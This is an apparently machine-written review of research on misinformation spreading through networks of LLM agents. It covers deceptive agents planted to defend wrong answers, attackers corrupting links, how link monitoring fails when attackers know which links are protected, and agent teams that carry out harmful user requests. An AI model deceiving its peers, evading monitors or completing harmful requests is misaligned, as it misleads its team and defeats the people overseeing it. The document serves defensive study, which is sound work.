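| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.03 | mostly believe |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.10 | −0.02 | mostly believe |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.11 | −0.04 | reject |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.19 | −0.09 | reject |
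| Mistral-7B | +0.05 | −0.08 | reject |

The two smallest Qwen models became more confident in both true and false claims, which Dhayalkar calls assent rather than evidence gathering. Llama became more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones. A correction should therefore have a clear advantage over a false claim in a team of Llama agents, but almost none in a team of the smallest Qwen agents. Some of these changes may not come from the peer, because the models' confidence also changed when they were asked to reconsider without hearing from anyone.

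Dhayalkar fitted a function to each model's measured responses and simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 graphs. The graph's connectivity and the number of neighbours each agent had explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. Dhayalkar also ran live populations of 12 agents for eight rounds on complete, ring, star and small-world graphs (mostly local links with a few long ones). Changing the graph moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

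The live runs make the result more credible than a simulation alone would, but neither the simulations nor the live runs tested what cutting links does in an ordinary debate. Sparse debate works by reducing each agent's exposure to the others, which this design held constant. In the simulations, each agent read one randomly chosen neighbour per round, however many it had, and the live runs also paired each agent with a single neighbour. An agent in a complete graph therefore read no more than an agent in a ring.

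The agents also exchanged only a percentage and a short phrase about it, so they could not refute a claim, and a missing link could not block a refutation. In the simulations, Dhayalkar varied the starting confidence of the whole population rather than placing one deviant in a team that was otherwise right. Some runs fixed up to a tenth of the agents at 95% confidence in the claim, whether it was true or false, so these agents resembled deceptive ones when the claim was a myth. They moved the final average by at most 0.15 but often prevented the others from agreeing.

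The models tested are also far smaller than most that companies use as agents, and Dhayalkar warns that the findings may not extend to much larger ones. Size alone didn't predict the outcome, since populations of the 7B Qwen model mostly believed the false claims and those of the 3B model rejected them. For debates in which agents exchange arguments, the live experiments by Becker and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues are better evidence, though both were limited to small, fully connected teams. Dhayalkar's conclusion about models fits Hao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o adopted a bare wrong answer about three times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

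### Messages shown and messages that count

The communication graph records what an agent can read, which may differ from what changes its answer. Several studies from 2026 measure the two separately. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) counts how often an agent reads a persuader directly and how often it hears the same content from a peer who is already persuaded, then estimates the change in belief associated with each. The researchers did not assign these exposures at random, so the estimates may partly reflect which agents heard more. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) checks whether an agent's neighbours follow its changes more closely than they would in randomly rewired networks where every agent has the same number of links. This comparison is useful because copies of one model may change their beliefs in the same direction without influencing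 each other.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, turn the distinction into a model. Each source j has a score s(i, j) for reader i, which is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's prominence in the network. The source's actual influence on the reader is

C(i, j) = s(i, j)^(1/β) / (the sum of s(i, k)^(1/β) over all sources k).

The parameter β sets how widely an agent spreads its attention among its peers. Suppose an agent reads four peers with scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The highest-scoring peer has 40% of the influence at β = 1, 77% at β = 0.3 and 30% at β = 3. When β is low, a graph with many links can behave like one in which every agent listens to the same peer.

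For wide attention, Liu and colleagues prove that a team whose members average their beliefs is worth (Σd)² / Σd² independent agents, where d is each agent's number of links. A ring of six and a complete graph of six are both worth six, while a star of six is worth 3.3 because its hub's belief gets too much weight. In this model, as in the tally model of *Debate or Vote*, giving every agent the same number of links matters more than giving them many.

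The experiments used teams of mostly Qwen2.5-7B agents, with a confident but wrong agent in the most prominent position. In HiddenBench, 24 agents each hold a different clue to a problem, and in Werewolf, 16 agents try to identify a hidden adversary. Widening attention raised accuracy by 0.64 in HiddenBench and 0.61 in Werewolf. When the researchers removed the confident but wrong agent, the failure under narrow attention disappeared.

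The system controlled attention by including in each prompt only the messages from the smallest set of peers that held 90% of the influence. In the example above, an agent would see messages from all four peers at β = 1 and from only the most prominent one at β = 0.1. The experiment therefore shows how much damage cutting messages can do when the remaining ones come from the same wrong agent, but not how selectively a model reads a long prompt.

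Model size can't explain the difference between this large effect and Dhayalkar's near-zero effect, because the models were of similar size. The agents in HiddenBench needed one another's clues to find the answer, and the width of attention changed how many peers they read. Dhayalkar's agents could share only their confidence, and each read one neighbour per round in every graph.

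## Is there a number of links that is both accurate and safe?

In a model by Niu and colleagues, some teams have a range of links per agent that is both accurate and safe. In one example, each agent in a team of 32 needs between 16 and 24 neighbours. The range depends heavily on how often agents pass on a false claim. The model assumes that agents' errors are independent and leaves out corrections that travel from one agent to another. When those corrections are included, extra links can favour the truth.

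### When does a false claim grow?

The model uses the four groups of agents described earlier: not reached, exposed, repeating and corrected. A repeating agent exposes its neighbours until it corrects itself. An agent can also check the facts before it hears the claim, and a corrected agent can become vulnerable again.

Whether the claim grows from a small start depends on the spread factor

R = q · t · ρ(A).

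Here q is the chance that an exposure leads an agent to repeat the claim, and t is the average number of times that a repeating agent exposes each neighbour before it stops. A is the link matrix, a grid with a 1 for every pair of linked agents and a 0 elsewhere, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue. In a regular graph, where every agent has k links, ρ(A) equals k and R is the average number of agents that one repeating agent converts. The claim tends to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1.

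In other graphs, ρ(A) also depends on how the links are arranged. It is 1.80 for a chain of six agents and 2.24 for a star of six, although both have five links. The star's hub receives the claim from any agent and can pass it to all the others.

A designer can lower R without cutting links by using corrections to reduce q or t. If more agents check the facts in advance or reject the claim on reading it, q falls. If repeating agents correct themselves sooner, t falls. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses a related model and reports that a defence combining trust weights, outside fact checks and the isolation of unreliable agents lowered the spread factor from 1.08 to 0.81. In a regular graph, cutting a quarter of the links would lower R by the same proportion.

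### Adding an accuracy requirement

Fewer links always make R smaller, so Niu and colleagues also model how links can improve accuracy. Each agent has one signal about the right answer, reads one more from each neighbour, and takes the majority answer. The signals are independent, each is right with probability p, and a coin toss settles ties. The smallest degree, or number of neighbours, at which an agent's majority answer reaches the target accuracy is k*.

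For p = 0.65, an agent alone is right 65% of the time, an agent with two neighbours 72%, and an agent with 14 neighbours 88.7%. A fifteenth neighbour adds nothing, because an even number of signals can tie. With 16 neighbours, the majority is right 90.1% of the time, so k* is 16 for a target of 90%.

If every agent has at least k* neighbours, ρ(A) is at least k*, because the largest eigenvalue is never below the average degree. So R is at least q·t·k*. If that product is 1 or more, no graph meets both requirements. If it is below 1, a regular graph of degree k* meets both, and no other accurate graph has a lower R. The workable degrees in regular graphs are

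k* ≤ k < 1/(q·t).

The table applies this to 32 agents with t = 0.12.

| Chance q that exposure leads to repeating | R at degree 16 | R in the complete graph (degree 31) | Upper limit 1/(q·t) | Workable degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 12.5 | none |

Moderate density is the best choice only in the middle row. In the top row, the complete graph is both safe and the most accurate, at 95.8%. In the bottom row, no number of neighbours is both accurate and safe, because an agent needs at least 16 to be accurate but can have at most 12 to be safe.

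Small changes to the inputs can create or remove a solution. In the bottom row, lowering the target from 90% to 87% would make degree 12 acceptable. If each signal were right 70% of the time, eight neighbours would be enough for 90%, and R would be 0.64 even at q = 2/3. But if each signal were right only 60% of the time, even the complete graph would reach 87%, short of the 90% target.

The value of t matters as much, and 0.12 seems low for debate. An agent that repeats a claim in only one round before the last exposes each neighbour once, so t is about 1. With t = 1 and q = 1/3, the degree must stay below 3. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, agents would have to be right slightly more than 80% of the time on their own to reach 90% with their neighbours' help.

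The accuracy requirement also applies to each agent's own answer, but a debate usually ends in a vote. If 32 independent agents are each right 65% of the time, a vote over their first answers is right 95.8% of the time with no links. A team that votes therefore doesn't need k* neighbours per agent to pool its signals. The requirement makes more sense when each agent must act on its own conclusion.

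### How safe is a spread factor below 1?

Niu and colleagues checked the threshold with 21,000 simulated runs on regular graphs of 32 agents, counting an outbreak when at least seven agents came to repeat the claim. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at degree 16, where R is 0.64, and in 19.6% at degree 30, where R is 1.20. With q = 2/3, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%. In a team of this size, the risk rises gradually instead of jumping at R = 1, so some claims spread below the threshold and many die out above it.

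The threshold suits a mistaken agent better than a deceptive one. In the model, every repeating agent eventually stops, so a claim with R below 1 disappears. A deceptive agent never stops and keeps converting others. In a large team, if I honest agents are repeating the claim on average, the deviant and these agents together must convert as many as correct themselves, so I = R(I + 1), which gives

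I = R/(1 − R).

At R = 0.64, about 1.8 honest agents would be repeating the claim at any time, compared with nine at R = 0.9. A designer guarding against a deceptive agent would want R well below 1.

R also describes growth over many steps in a large network, and small or sparse teams leave little room for such growth. In a ring, a claim can reach new agents only at the two ends of the stretch of agents who already accept it, so it cannot spread exponentially, however persuasive it is. In a three-round debate, a claim made in round 1 has only two chances to spread before the vote.

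### Does each link add exposure?

So far, an agent with more neighbours has exposed more agents without exposing any one of them less. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender with a fixed total exposure b that it divides among its recipients. Each of k neighbours then receives b/k, and in a regular graph the degree cancels out:

R = q · (b/k) · k = q · b.

The same result provably holds for any graph in which every agent has someone to send to. With b = 1.8 and q = 1/3, R is 0.6 at every degree. The risk of an outbreak can still vary with the graph. In the simulations with q = 2/3 and a fixed budget, the risk ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, although R was always 1.2.

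The result has a precedent in research on disease. Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009), in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, show that if an infected individual contacts one neighbour at a time, the threshold doesn't depend on the network. If it contacts all of them, a larger ρ(A) lets weaker diseases spread. They also cover cases in between. In a regular graph, an agent that makes m contacts with randomly chosen neighbours, possibly the same one twice, reaches

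k · (1 − (1 − 1/k)^m)

different neighbours on average. With two contacts, this is 1.5 in a ring and 1.8 in a complete graph of six, and it stays below 2 at any density. An agent that contacts everyone reaches two neighbours in the ring and five in the complete graph.

Debate is closer to exposure per link, because the system copies an agent's full answer to every neighbour. But agents may divide their attention among their neighbours. If an agent with k neighbours gives each one's claim a 1/k share, and q falls in proportion, R would again be independent of density. The tally model of *Debate or Vote* works roughly like this, since one false answer is a smaller share of what an agent reads when it has more peers. Dhayalkar's simulated agents read one random neighbour per round in every graph, so density should have only a weak effect there, as the simulations found.

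A limit on communication would apply to honest answers too. If senders have a fixed budget or readers have limited attention, sixteen neighbours no longer provide sixteen full signals. Extra links may then do little harm but also add little accuracy. In their fixed-budget case, Niu and colleagues still use the original accuracy curve, which assumes that every neighbour's signal arrives.

### The test with Grok 4.3

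The Grok 4.3 experiment described earlier also included a graph of degree 4. It used 36 fictional yes-or-no tasks, and on 12 of them the researchers followed the planted claim until it stopped spreading.

| Degree | Neighbours misled, average | Share of exposed neighbours | Final share of the other five agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.667 | one third | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third | 0.333 |
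| 5 (complete graph) | 1.667 | one third | 0.333 |

The number of neighbours misled rises exactly in proportion to the degree, but only because the reliability scores in the prompts fixed the rate at which agents adopted a false report. The agents' private sources had scores of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90, and a false report from a peer always had a score of 0.80. Grok followed the higher score and answered that it was unsure when the scores were tied, so the false report could mislead only the agents whose sources had scores of 0.74 and 0.78, a third of the team.

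The results can be worked out without running a language model. Suppose the two vulnerable agents are next to each other in the ring, and the source of the false claim can be in any of the six positions. If the source is one of the two, the other adopts the claim. If it is next to the pair, both adopt it, one after the other. In the remaining two positions, the claim reaches no vulnerable agent. The average over the six positions is one misled agent out of five, or 0.200, as in the experiment. At degree 4, the claim reaches every vulnerable agent from any position, so the complete graph cannot spread it further.

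Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of instruction-following. It doesn't measure how often Grok would believe a peer's argument, or whether that rate would change if it read arguments from more peers.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure agents' responses instead of setting them in advance. They estimate how strongly each agent reacts to an error by running the same question with and without an inserted error and comparing what the agent reads and writes. They then combine these estimates along every path through the system. A debate with a fixed number of rounds has a finite number of paths, so the method doesn't need a threshold above which errors grow without limit. Across three Qwen models, its predictions of how much inserted errors would change the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured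 changes, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical prediction.

This approach could replace the assumed q with measured responses, which may differ between agents, but it has no separate term for a peer's correction. The fitted effects are never negative, so one message cannot cancel another, and a correction can only appear as a weaker response to the error.

### What if corrections spread too?

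In the model by Niu and colleagues, agents correct themselves at their own rates and links never carry corrections, so every added link helps the false claim spread. The benefit of links appears only in a separate calculation with no deviant, so the model cannot represent a case where a missing link stops a refutation from reaching an agent.

Older models of rumours and diseases let two rivals spread at once. When both are rare, the rivalry barely affects whether either starts to grow. In *May the Best Meme Win!*, Sahneh and Scoglio (2013) show that a rival does not change the threshold for this initial growth, because almost everyone is still undecided. In *Analysis of the effectiveness of the truth-spreading strategy for inhibiting rumors*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2017) also let believers in the rumour convert directly to the truth and back. The rumour still dies out if it spreads too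 weakly among undecided people, regardless of how the truth spreads.

Once the correction has spread, however, the false claim has fewer agents left to recruit. In the model by Sahneh and Scoglio, an agent can hold one of two rival messages or neither, and it has to drop one before adopting the other. A message's strength is the rate at which it passes along a link divided by the rate at which agents drop it. In a regular graph of degree k, a correction of strength c that is spreading alone settles at a share

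y = 1 − 1/(c·k)

of the agents, provided that c·k is above 1. That leaves a share of 1/(c·k) undecided. If the false claim has strength f, each agent holding it can now recruit

f · k · 1/(c·k) = f/c

others. The degree has cancelled out, and the claim grows only if it is stronger than the correction. The next table takes f = 0.3 and c = 0.4.

| Degree | Claim alone (f·k) | Correction alone (c·k) | Long-run outcome with both |
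|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | both die out |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | only the correction survives |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | only the correction survives |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | only the correction survives |

When the false claim and the correction both spread, degrees of 4 and above are safe in the long run, but the ring is too sparse to sustain the correction. A designer who considered only the false claim would reject every degree from 4 upwards. If the false claim were the stronger message, links would help it in the same way. Sahneh and Scoglio prove that when both messages travel over identical links, even a slightly stronger one eventually eliminates the other, whatever the shape of the network. The two can coexist if they travel over different links.

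Hao and colleagues measured acceptance rates of about 32% for false claims and 40% for corrections. These rates would favour the correction if agents dropped both equally quickly, but f/c would be 0.8, so the number of agents holding the false claim would shrink by only a fifth in each generation of spread. About half would remain after three generations. Debates usually end long before the stronger message has displaced the weaker one, and a deceptive agent that never drops its claim keeps that claim from disappearing.

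Where a correction starts can also matter. Funk, Gilad and colleagues (2009), in *The spread of awareness and its impact on epidemic outbreaks*, modelled people who take precautions after hearing about a disease. In a population where everyone mixes, awareness made outbreaks smaller but didn't change the epidemic threshold. When awareness arose close to the outbreak, it could completely stop a moderately infectious disease. The effect was stronger when awareness and infection travelled over the same links, especially in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other. In a debate, claims and corrections travel over the same links. A ring of six agents has no clustering and a complete graph has the most possible, so this mechanism might favour the dense graph if arguments behave like warnings about a disease.

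### How far does the claim reach in the end?

Even when corrections use the same links, density can increase the final number of believers. Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues (2016), in *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking*, modelled a hoax that competes with its own debunking. Let B be the number of an undecided agent's neighbours who believe the hoax and F the number who spread the fact check. In each step, the agent adopts the hoax with probability

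β · B(1 + α) / (B(1 + α) + F(1 − α)),

where β is the overall rate of spread and α is the hoax's credibility. The fact check gets the rest of β. Believers can also check the hoax themselves, and agents on either side can forget and become undecided again.

When α = 0.3 and an agent has one neighbour who believes the hoax and one who rejects it, 65% of adoptions go to the hoax. The share is the same with two of each, because agents respond to the proportion of neighbours on each side. In the model's equations, whether the hoax disappears depends on its credibility and on how often agents check and forget, but not on β. In a simpler version where believers check with probability 1 − α, the hoax disappears if the probability of forgetting is at most (1 − α)²/(1 + α²), which is 0.2 when α = 0.5.

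*Misinformation Dissemination* (Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2024) used the same rules to simulate random networks of 1,000 people. Denser networks ended up with more believers at every level of gullibility tested. In one setting, adding links within a minority that made up 20% of the network also raised the share of believers in the majority, from about 2% to 10%.

The rules give the hoax two advantages that it may lack in debate. First, at α = 0.3, a neighbour who believes the hoax counts almost twice as much as one who spreads the fact check. Second, if a simulation starts with only believers, no fact check can spread until one of them checks the hoax, whereas in a debate some honest agents often have the right answer in round 1. Still, the result shows that allowing corrections to spread is not enough to make dense networks safe.

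Tambuscio and colleagues also split their network into a gullible group and a sceptical one. Links between the groups spread the fact check to the gullible agents when agents rarely forgot, but spread the hoax to the sceptics when agents often forgot. Debaters usually see their previous answers and forget little, so a team that mixes weaker and stronger models may resemble the first case, in which the links help.

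Which message wins can depend more on the agents than on the graph. Yang and colleagues simulated 4,096 random combinations of rates on one network of 100 people, starting with one believer in the rumour and one in the truth. Only the rumour survived in 1,764 cases, only the truth in 1,770, both in 468, and neither in 94.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Even without a deviant, the accuracy requirement assumes that neighbours make independent errors. Copies of one model often fail on the same questions. *PACE* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes K correlated votes are worth:

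K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)·s),

where s is the correlation between two agents' answers. When s is 0, all K votes count. As K grows, K_eff approaches 1/s, so with s = 0.4 no number of agents is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

The example with 32 agents needed 17 independent signals, and by this formula 32 agents provide that many only if s is below about 0.03. Measured correlations are much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item among about a thousand.

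*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.91 across estimation questions, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. On any single question, the same model's answers varied independently around their own average, but that average was biased, and asking more copies of the model could not remove the bias.

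With such biases, more neighbours can lower accuracy. Suppose agents are right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 35% on the rest, for an average of 65%. The correlation between two agents is then 0.40, close to that of the nine judges. The majority among an agent and two neighbours is right 64% of the time. With 16 neighbours, this falls to 55%, because the majority is almost always right on the easy questions but wrong 90% of the time on the hard ones. No number of neighbours raises accuracy to 90%, and an agent is most accurate when it reads nobody.

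Using different models should reduce the problem but not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models share errors, and share more of them if they have the same developer or base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors.

Communication adds to the correlation. In a simple model from *PACE*, each of K agents copies a randomly chosen peer in each round with probability g and otherwise keeps its answer. As in the tally model, average accuracy stays the same, but after n revisions the correlation is 1 − (1 − h)^n, where

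h = 2g(1 − g)/(K − 1) + (K − 2)g²/(K − 1)².

For six agents with g = 1/2, h is 0.14. Six independent first answers are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes after two revisions and 1.6 after five.

*Who Convinced Whom?* measured the same loss of independence in debates among three copies of a model. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, the three together were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered without reading one another. In three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common with communication than without. Every agent read both of the others in these debates, so the experiment doesn't show how much independence a sparser graph would preserve.

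## Why do some experiments find dense networks safer?

Dense networks look safer in experiments that corrupt one link or make agents fail at random, but riskier when one agent defends the same false answer to every agent that reads its messages. The task matters too, because agents answering the same question can check what they hear, while agents that hold separate facts often can't. Part of the disagreement also comes from where the deceptive agent is placed, since the main study favouring sparse networks placed it more centrally in some graphs than in others.

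### Four conflicting results

The main evidence against dense networks comes from *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Six copies of GPT-4o-mini answered questions for ten rounds, and one of them had instructions to defend a wrong answer as its own opinion and rebut anyone who disagreed. On 153 statements of fact, the average accuracy of the five honest agents fell from 95.0% in round 1 to 66.8% in round 10 when the network was a star. In a chain, it was still 84.2% in round 10. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that forced errors spread less in a chain.

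*NetSafe* also concludes that larger networks are more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is weak. The star scored 74.9% with seven honest agents and 71.1% with nine, both higher than the 66.8% it scored with five.

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. All the agents were honest, but the researchers intercepted the messages on one link at a time and replaced them with plausible but false information. In a customer-service task, this turned a right decision into a wrong one about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a complete graph (a "mesh" in the paper). In debate, the rate reached only about 7%.

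In *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), every agent had the same chance of giving a random answer in each round, and a majority vote decided the outcome. Across 30 random graphs, teams with more links generally kept more of their accuracy as random answers became more common.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found no consistent ranking of layouts by safety. They gave teams harmful requests and counted how often the teams carried them out. With GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest layout for browser tasks, and the chain was the riskiest for coding and desktop tasks. The newer GPT-5.4 carried out at most 3% of the browser requests in any of these layouts.

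### One corrupted link or one deviant agent

The chain in *MESA* has five agents and four one-way links. The complete graph has twenty links, one in each direction between every pair of agents. One corrupted link is therefore a quarter of the chain's links but a twentieth of the complete graph's. In the chain, the agent that reads the false message receives no other messages from the team, and every later agent depends on what it writes. In the complete graph, that agent also reads three intact messages, and the other three agents receive the sender's real message.

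A deviant agent sends its claim to every agent it is linked to. In the complete graph, that is all four of the others, so the whole team reads the claim at once.

A simple example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose there are five agents, and each believes any false message it reads. The agents in the chain write in turn, and those in the complete graph read one another once. Either one agent decides the team's answer (the last one, in the chain) or all five vote on it. The table shows how many of the possible faults would make the answer wrong.

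| Fault | Source of the answer | Chain | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted link | deciding agent | 4 of 4 links | 4 of 20 links |
| One corrupted link | vote | 2 of 4 links | 0 of 20 links |
| One deviant agent | deciding agent | 5 of 5 agents | 5 of 5 agents |
| One deviant agent | vote | 3 of 5 agents | 5 of 5 agents |

Corrupting the chain's last link misleads only the fifth agent. That makes the team's answer wrong if the fifth agent decides it, but changes only one vote if the team votes. Corrupting the first link misleads four agents and changes the result in both cases. In the complete graph, a corrupted link misleads one agent, while a deviant agent misleads all the others. When the team votes, the complete graph is therefore safer against a corrupted link, and the chain is safer against a deviant agent. Real agents reject many false messages, so actual failure rates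 are lower than this analysis implies.

*NetSafe* measures the average accuracy of the honest agents, with no vote or deciding agent. That average doesn't determine how the team would vote. If the five honest agents average 80%, one of them could be wrong on every question, and a vote would always be right. Or all five could be wrong on the same fifth of the questions, and a vote would be right 80% of the time.

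The *MESA* rates apply once a given link is corrupt, but the complete graph has five times as many links that could become corrupt as the chain. If every link has the same small probability ε of carrying false information, the chance of a wrong decision is about 4 × 0.35ε = 1.4ε in the chain and 20 × 0.10ε = 2ε in the complete graph. The complete graph would fail more often, even though each corrupt link does less damage there. *MESA* is therefore evidence that dense networks are safer against an attacker who can reach a fixed number of links, but not necessarily against faults that can occur on any link.

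In another test, the attacker could corrupt three links and knew which two the operator was protecting. The attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time in the sparser layouts, but only about 7% of the time when every agent was linked to every other. One deviant agent in that complete graph controls only slightly more than three links, so this is some evidence that density can protect against more than a single bad message. But the three corrupted links could belong to different senders, whose other messages would still be honest.

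### Random errors and a repeated false answer

*ResMAS* measures how well a team withstands failures. If F(p) is its accuracy when each agent gives a random answer with probability p in every round, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) · ∫₀¹ F(p) dp.

On average over all failure rates, a team with R = 0.8 keeps 80% of the accuracy it has when no agent fails. Zhou and colleagues estimate R from six failure rates between 0 and 1.

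Random failures are easier to outvote than a deviant's claim because they rarely produce the same wrong answer. Suppose four agents in a team of ten are right and the other six each pick one of ten options at random. The right answer wins the vote about 99% of the time. If the six all give the same wrong answer, the right answer always loses.

The same difference affects whether an agent benefits from reading more neighbours. The table gives the chance that an agent ends up right if it adopts the most common answer among its neighbours and breaks ties at random.

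| Chance that a neighbour is wrong | One neighbour | Three neighbours, wrong answers all different | Three neighbours, wrong answers all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 74% | 65% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 35% |

When most of an agent's neighbours are wrong, reading three of their answers helps if the errors are scattered but hurts if the neighbours share the same wrong answer. Extra links will therefore look safer in experiments where agents fail at random than in those where agents push a single false answer.

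The failures in *ResMAS* were also brief. An agent that gave a random answer in one round could recover in the next by reading its neighbours' messages, and extra links gave it more messages to read. A deceptive agent doesn't recover in this way.

Even for random failures, the evidence that links help is limited. The 30 graphs differed in the number of agents as well as links, and larger teams were also more resilient, so some of the benefit may come from team size. Zhou and colleagues later trained a model to design resilient graphs and wrote a separate prompt for each agent. For ten agents on mathematics problems, resilience was 0.813 with 10 one-way links, 0.807 with 20 and 0.806 with 30. Doubling the team to twenty agents, with the same number of links per agent, raised it to between 0.849 and 0.856. Results on the other two tasks were irregular. None of the ten-agent graphs had more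 than a third of the possible links, so the results are weak evidence about complete graphs.

### Shared questions and separate facts

The customer-service task in *MESA* divides the relevant facts among five agents. One sees the customer's request, another sees the order records, a third sees the company's policy, a fourth handles transactions, and a supervisor oversees the case. If the supervisor receives a false message that an order is still within the return period, it has no order records to check the claim against. A complete graph helps because the true information can reach the supervisor by another route.

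In debate, every agent has the question and can work out the answer alone. *MESA* gives a figure of 7% for debate, which appears to be the average for the most vulnerable layout. If so, the number of links could make little difference there. The large gap between the chain and the complete graph is therefore better evidence about teams that divide up information than about ordinary debate.

But sharing a question doesn't always make a claim easy to check. All the agents in *NetSafe* shared the question, yet one deceptive agent lowered accuracy by 9 to 26 percentage points on statements of fact, depending on the graph, compared with 4 to 5 on word problems. An agent can redo a calculation, but it can check a fact only against its memory. The statements were also supposed to be true, so the deceptive agent could often argue that they were incomplete. In one debate with two deceptive agents,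 an honest agent came to reject a correct statement of the first law of thermodynamics because the statement didn't mention that energy can change form.

What each agent knows also helps explain the results of Hagag and colleagues, although in their experiment the harmful request came from the user, the team had no deviant agent and the agents did not vote. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that GPT-4o completed.

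| Task | One agent | Star | Chain | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Coding | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Desktop | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the complete graph was safest on browser tasks because every agent could see the whole request and refuse it, whereas in the star a central agent split the request into small steps and gave each specialist only its own step. In the coding chain, agents worked in the usual order of design, coding, review and testing, and a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

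The ranking also changed with the model. On browser tasks, Qwen3-VL completed 37% of harmful requests in the star, 21% in the chain and 20% in the complete graph. Llama 70B completed 35%, 26% and 36%, respectively. GPT-5.4 varied little on browser and coding tasks because it refused almost everything. On desktop tasks, it completed 11.4% in the chain and 6.8% in each of the other two layouts, a difference of only two requests out of 44.

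These results show that changing a layout can change how much of the task each agent sees, which can affect safety as much as the number of links does. They leave open whether a dense debate would resist a deceptive agent.

### Choosing which links to monitor

When facts are divided among agents, most successful corruptions can come through a few links. In the customer-service task, the most damaging fifth of the links accounted for 59% of them. An operator could therefore keep every link and check messages only on the most damaging ones.

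The MESA method is designed to find them without observing any attacks. It first scores each link on six properties of the graph, such as how many shortest paths use the link and whether messages have another route. It then runs ordinary tasks with the link removed, and again with the link's messages replaced by uninformative text, and records how much accuracy falls each time. A link's priority is its average rank on these eight measures.

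The researchers combined this ranking with a detector that checks whether a message's claims agree with the reader's information from other sources. If they don't, the system replaces the message with a neutral placeholder and reruns the rest of the task.

| Links monitored | Corruptions prevented | Accuracy on tasks without corruption |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| The fifth ranked highest | 32.2% | 93.3% |
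| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring the highest-ranked fifth of links prevented almost as many wrong decisions as monitoring every link, and it blocked fewer honest messages. But even full monitoring stopped only about a third of the corruptions. The estimates are also uncertain because they come from ten combinations of model and layout. The 95% intervals are 21% to 44% for the highest-ranked links and 0% to 29% for random ones.

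A fixed choice of protected links also becomes a weakness if an attacker learns it. In a test on three sparse layouts with two protected links, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew only the ranking and 58.3% when it knew which links the operator had protected. Choosing the two at random from the four highest-ranked links raised the first rate to 12.8% and lowered the second to 47.8%.

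The ranking would probably help less in a debate, because no single link matters much when several agents can supply the same information. In a software task where all agents had the same specification, the highest-ranked links covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful corruptions than randomly chosen links did.

### A deviant agent at the centre

*NetSafe* put its deceptive agent at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the centre of the star, so its comparison of graphs is partly a comparison of positions. The "star" also seems to have extra links. Its reported efficiency, a measure of how short the paths between agents are, is 0.833. That matches a wheel, which is a star whose outer agents also form a ring, whereas a true star of six agents would score 0.667. The hub's reported centrality also matches a wheel.

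The next table shows how many honest agents read the deceptive one directly, and what share of the messages they read came from it. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in round 10, in percentage points, compared with the same graph without a deceptive agent.

| Graph | Honest agents reading the deceptive one | Its share of what they read | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
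| Chain (at the end) | 1 | 1/2 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Ring | 2 | 1/2 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Tree (at the root) | 2 | 1/3 or 1/2 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| "Star" (at the hub) | 5 | 1/3 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 1/5 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

All five honest agents read the deceptive one in both the wheel and the complete graph. The complete graph has five more links, all between honest agents, and it lost about half as much accuracy as the wheel on factual questions and less than half as much on common-sense questions. In this comparison, the additional links made the team safer. The chain did even better on those two tasks because only one honest agent read the false claim directly.

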